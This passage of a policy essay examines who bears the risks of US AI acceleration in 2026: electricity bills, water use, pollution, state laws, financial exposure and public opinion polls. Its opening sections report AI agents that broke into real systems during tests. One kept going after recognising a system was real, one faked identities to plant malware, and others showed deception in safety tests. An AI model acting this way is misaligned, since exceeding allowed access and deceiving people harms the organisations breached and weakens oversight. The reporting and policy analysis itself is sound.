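Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though the distinction makes no difference to the victims. Its view is partly fair, since the models had false information about where they were. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, and Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 went too far regardless of what it had been told.

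The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A victim could therefore have gone about three months without knowing that it should change its passwords or warn its customers, or that it might have someone to sue.

More cases followed within a week. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes disclosures that OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute made on the same day. In one case an agent had faked identities to plant malware, and in another an agent had broken into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that the British evaluation involved agents running on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

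The public learned largely what the companies chose to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a 23-page report on its break-in, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more "in the coming weeks". To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing facts that outsiders might never have traced to them, but a company with less to gain from a reputation for safety might have kept quiet.

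The 2023 order would probably not have prevented any of this. It covered test results and security plans, not accidents during tests, and officials already knew that these models were good at hacking. It is also unclear whether state law required a report. Most of the incidents covered by California's frontier law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which happened here. The repeal harmed potential victims mainly by removing a reporting system that a later administration could have extended to accidents like these.

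Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models if the homeland security secretary ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that companies would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they occurred outside structured testing. All the Anthropic and Hugging Face break-ins happened during tests. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may explain the gap.

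The known damage from these incidents so far is stolen credentials, exposed data and the cost of cleaning up. Nobody has documented a death or the failure of an essential service. The fear is that a more capable model could do the same thing to a hospital or a water company, with no more warning.

### People who rely on state law

The campaign against state AI laws threatens two kinds of protection. Laws on frontier AI give the public some information about dangerous models, and laws on automated decisions protect individuals from mistakes or discrimination by software.

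The clearest loss so far is in Colorado, which weakened its AI law under federal pressure, though it might have done so anyway. The original law would have required companies that used AI to screen job applicants to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. With fewer duties on companies to test these systems, rejected applicants have to do more to find faults themselves, but each applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the software treats a whole group badly.

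Federal law still forbids discrimination in hiring, whether by a person or a program. Job applicants over 40 have used that law to sue Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. But in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group. Software often discriminates in this way, since its developers rarely intend it to discriminate. Someone who loses a state protection may therefore have weaker federal protection too, and a private lawsuit may be the only option left.

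Nobody has yet overturned the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois passed, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027, so the loss of their protections is still only a fear. If Congress overrides these laws without imposing equivalent duties, the public will know less about frontier models than it does now.

### Electricity customers and neighbours of data centres

The best evidence on electricity bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. For the year that began in June 2025, the price PJM paid was about nine times the previous year's, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centres, including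 some that were only forecast. The average household was due to pay about $18 a month more in western Maryland and $16 more in Ohio.

Two more auctions brought the data centres' share to $23.1 billion, about half of what customers will pay for capacity over three years. Some of these data centres may never open, but customers will have paid for the capacity anyway.

Elsewhere, new demand may have kept prices down. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. A grid has large fixed costs, and spreading them over more electricity use lowers what each customer pays, but only while the grid has spare capacity. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres in the state had been paying their full share, but expected growth in demand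 to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040.

Since May 2025 the Energy Department has added another cost by ordering several old power plants to stay open past their retirement dates, citing a shortage of electricity. Keeping one coal plant in Michigan running until the end of September 2025 cost about $80 million more than the plant earned, and regulators let its owner recover such costs from customers across several states. The grid operator had already approved the plant's closure, though the department might argue that a blackout would cost more.

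Data centres can use a large share of a city's water, even though their share nationally is small. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, roughly a tenth of one percent of what public water systems supply. But in The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city dropped a lawsuit to keep the figures from a newspaper. Data centres can use far less water by recirculating it, though this may take more electricity.

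Air pollution is a bigger concern where data centres burn gas on site. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran up to 35 gas turbines without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, which counted them in aerial photographs. The county gave it permits for 15 in July 2025. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, were 79% higher near the site than before xAI arrived, although the average rose far less. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, which did not include ozone. Nobody has shown that the turbines made particular residents ill. Nationally, one group of researchers used a model to project that pollution linked to data centres could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year by 2030, but the estimate depends on what kind of power plants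 companies build.

People who live near data centres can also benefit from them. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and they supply nearly half of its property tax revenue.

Companies have begun promising to cover the costs their data centres create. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, and that it would replenish more water than it used. In March, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. These promises are useful, but a company could keep one and still raise everyone's bills by building its own gas plant, because it would then compete with utilities for scarce turbines and fuel.

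Binding rules are more reliable, and states have written most of them. In Ohio, large new data centres served by the utility AEP must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. After AEP introduced the rule, developers' requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been requesting power while other people bore the risk.

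### Taxpayers and investors

Taxpayers support data centres mostly through tax breaks. Most states exempt the equipment from sales tax. Virginia gave up $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 financial year, and its auditors estimated that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue for each dollar. In less than two years, Texas raised its estimate of the cost for 2025 from $130 million to about $1 billion. Legislators adopted many of these exemptions more than a decade ago to compete with other states for business, rather than with China.

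The federal tax law of July 2025 costs taxpayers less than it may appear to. It mostly lets companies take the same deductions sooner, so the lasting cost to the government is roughly the interest on the delayed tax payments.

The federal government also bears some of the risk directly. The Energy Department made a $1 billion loan for the reactor at Three Mile Island, and in August 2025 the government converted about $8.9 billion of support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of roughly 10%, so taxpayers gain or lose with the share price. There is no general federal guarantee for AI companies' debts. The White House has ruled out a bailout, though that promise would be hard to keep if a collapse in AI spending threatened banks.

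Investors have mostly chosen their exposure, although many savers barely know they have it. In late 2025 Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index had about $8,000 in Nvidia, and would have lost about $4,000 if Nvidia's share price had halved. In October 2025 the economist Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth.

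Trump added to this exposure in August 2025, when he told regulators to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to hold private assets. These include the private loans that pay for a growing number of data centres, such as Meta's $27 billion project in Louisiana. Workers might earn more from such loans, but the loans are hard to value and slow to sell when borrowers get into trouble.

The same Louisiana project exposes electricity customers to a fall in AI spending. The local utility is building three gas plants for it at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, and the plants should run for at least 30. If Meta leaves when the contract ends and no other large customer replaces it, households and other businesses may have to pay the remaining cost of the plants. Louisiana's regulators approved this arrangement, which did not require federal approval.

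### Other countries

Foreigners have no vote on American AI policy, but they use the same software and share any danger from a model that nobody can control. The package that Mythos 5 published was on a public registry, so it could have run in any country. Foreign investors would also lose money in a market crash, and Gopinath put their possible loss at $15 trillion.

Other countries could reduce some of the risks of acceleration through treaties or their own laws, but the race makes both harder. Abiri argues that each major power becomes wary of binding limits because they might restrain it more than its rival. At a 2023 international summit on AI safety in Britain, the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui insisted on every country's "equal right to develop and use AI", which Abiri reads as an implicit warning against restrictive rules. Countries also face American pressure over their own laws.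 In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies.

Other countries also receive some of the benefits, including cheap access to powerful models they did not pay to develop, but the gains may be very uneven. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected the gap to narrow. These figures measure only American opinion, and people in poorer countries may have different expectations.

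### Delay has victims too

Supporters of acceleration reply that slowing AI down would also expose people to risks they did not choose. In their view, a patient who dies a month before a new drug becomes available is as much a victim as someone whose data an AI agent steals, though much harder to identify. Cancer kills about 620,000 Americans a year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 5,000 more deaths.

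This is a strong argument against a long pause, if AI does bring such treatments and an early system does not cause a disaster. It is a much weaker defence of what the administration did. Reporting duties took developers almost no time, so the repeal saved few patients, if any. Drugs also need clinical trials, which take years even if AI finds the right molecule in a day. Funding trials might help patients more than loosening rules for AI companies.

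A Chinese lead in AI would also put Americans at risk. Chinese government hackers already break into American networks, and better AI would help them. With much stronger AI, the Chinese government might also act more boldly toward Taiwan, or sell surveillance systems to dictators on terms that America could not match. Americans would have even less influence over these risks than they have over their own companies.

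Some of this danger can reach Americans even if China does not lead in AI. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-backed group used the company's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. Anyone who steals or misuses an American model benefits from American progress, which is a reason for strict security at the labs. Biden had asked about lab security in his reporting rules and made it a condition of using federal land.

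### Whether the public accepts the trade

Most Americans don't seem willing to accept more risk for faster AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

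*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the same respondents considered keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important goal for government policy, while slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that rating. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so the answers don't show which one they would give up if the two conflicted.

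Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring a real trade-off. In this national poll of adults, released on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When respondents chose among four statements about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Nearly three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The poll followed weeks of warnings about rogue agents, which may have raised these figures.

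Other pollsters have asked whether people would favour caution on AI even if it meant falling behind China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll from the week when Trump signed his order against state AI laws and the days after it. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, summarises three surveys by the polling firm Change Research, one of which asked respondents to weigh stricter rules against losing the lead to China. In 2024, Time reported on an earlier poll of this kind by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

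| Poll | Sample | The cautious choice | The choice for speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in Time | Voters, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Fox News, in Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
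| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Fewer rules, to protect the lead | Majority for stricter rules; no figures in the summary |

The cautious option wins each time, but the wording favors it. Few people object to managing risks carefully. In the 2024 poll, respondents who chose caution could also assume that America was ahead and could stop everyone else, so they did not have to accept a Chinese lead. None of these questions included estimates of how likely a disaster was or how far behind America might fall.

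Another problem with asking people whether they would give up the lead is that many don't think America has it. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought America was. People who think China is ahead may not see stricter rules as giving up a lead.

Americans do care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead that high. RAND overstates these results in concluding that the public sees AI as a contest America must win, because a 6 is barely above the midpoint and respondents were not asked what they would sacrifice. A year later, 43% told Pew Research Center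 that American leadership was extremely or very important, but the two surveys' questions differ too much for the results to show that opinion has changed.

Poll wording about China can also favour speed. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that a plurality saw Chinese leadership in AI as a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, though rapid development was still a minority choice in its results. A poll on the other side, covered in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), was commissioned by a coalition of artists and musicians, who have their own reasons to want rules for AI. Gallup found majority support for both goals, with 79% wanting America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanting to keep safety rules.

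An experiment avoids some of these problems by making people choose between whole policies. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) recruited 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Each respondent chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in goal (safety or innovation), regulator (government or companies) and level of regulation (national or international). Respondents chose proposals with a safety goal 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation goal. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while in China the preference was not statistically significant.

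Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not mention falling behind China, so it can't settle that trade-off. But two of their other results bear on who makes these decisions. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Respondents in five of the countries favoured international rules, but those in the two countries that would matter most to an agreement did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents wanted national rules.

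The public also disagrees with the administration on particular policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a September survey of 1,000 people, found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 11% supported one. Even among Trump's strongest supporters, 42% were opposed and 25% were in favour. Electricity costs and water use were among the main objections in an earlier Quinnipiac poll that Texas Scorecard covered.

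The AI Policy Institute's results call for some caution because its respondents came from panels that people join voluntarily. It found that older voters were much more worried about AI than younger ones, whereas AP-NORC, which selects its panel at random, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Surveys with better samples do agree with the institute on the broad question of regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a representative group of 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

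Public opinion undercuts any claim that Americans have knowingly agreed to bear these risks for the sake of the race. It doesn't prove that a policy is wrong, and voters may know little about training runs or export controls.

### Which shifts came from federal policy

Most of the rise in electricity bills would have happened without Trump. The PJM auction that multiplied prices took place in July 2024, while Biden was president, and state regulators and grid operators set most of the rules on who pays for new lines and plants. Biden's condition that developers cover their own costs applied only to federal sites, so keeping it would have protected few households. The orders to keep old power plants open are the exception, because Washington made that decision and customers are paying for it.

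The same is true of most local harms. xAI started running turbines in Memphis in 2024, and local officials decided what to permit. Federal policy could matter more for the next gas-powered sites if the federal government weakens air permits or doesn't enforce the law.

Investors and AI companies created most of the financial exposure. Without the administration's encouragement, companies might have built somewhat less, leaving less to lose, but spending was already rising steeply before Trump took office. His order on retirement plans shifts risk more directly, though the effect will be small until many plans take it up.

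The 2026 break-ins probably would have happened under the 2023 order too, because they came from mistakes in testing and from models that had become very good at hacking. Federal policy had more influence on what followed. A different administration might by then have required companies to report such accidents promptly and compensate the victims.

The threat to state protections comes directly from federal policy. Without the December order, there would have been no task force to sue states, and the Justice Department would probably not have joined a technology company's case against Colorado. The loss of protections has been modest so far because courts, Congress and most states have not gone along with the policy.

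Trump's refusal of the slowdown that leading AI companies had proposed in September 2026 may turn out to be the largest shift in risk. If the companies were right that they needed more time to make their systems safe, everyone bears the added risk, including people in countries that had no part in the race. The refusal also spared Americans the danger of China overtaking them, if China would have used the time to do so. The decision was federal, and the companies could not easily have made up for it by slowing down individually.
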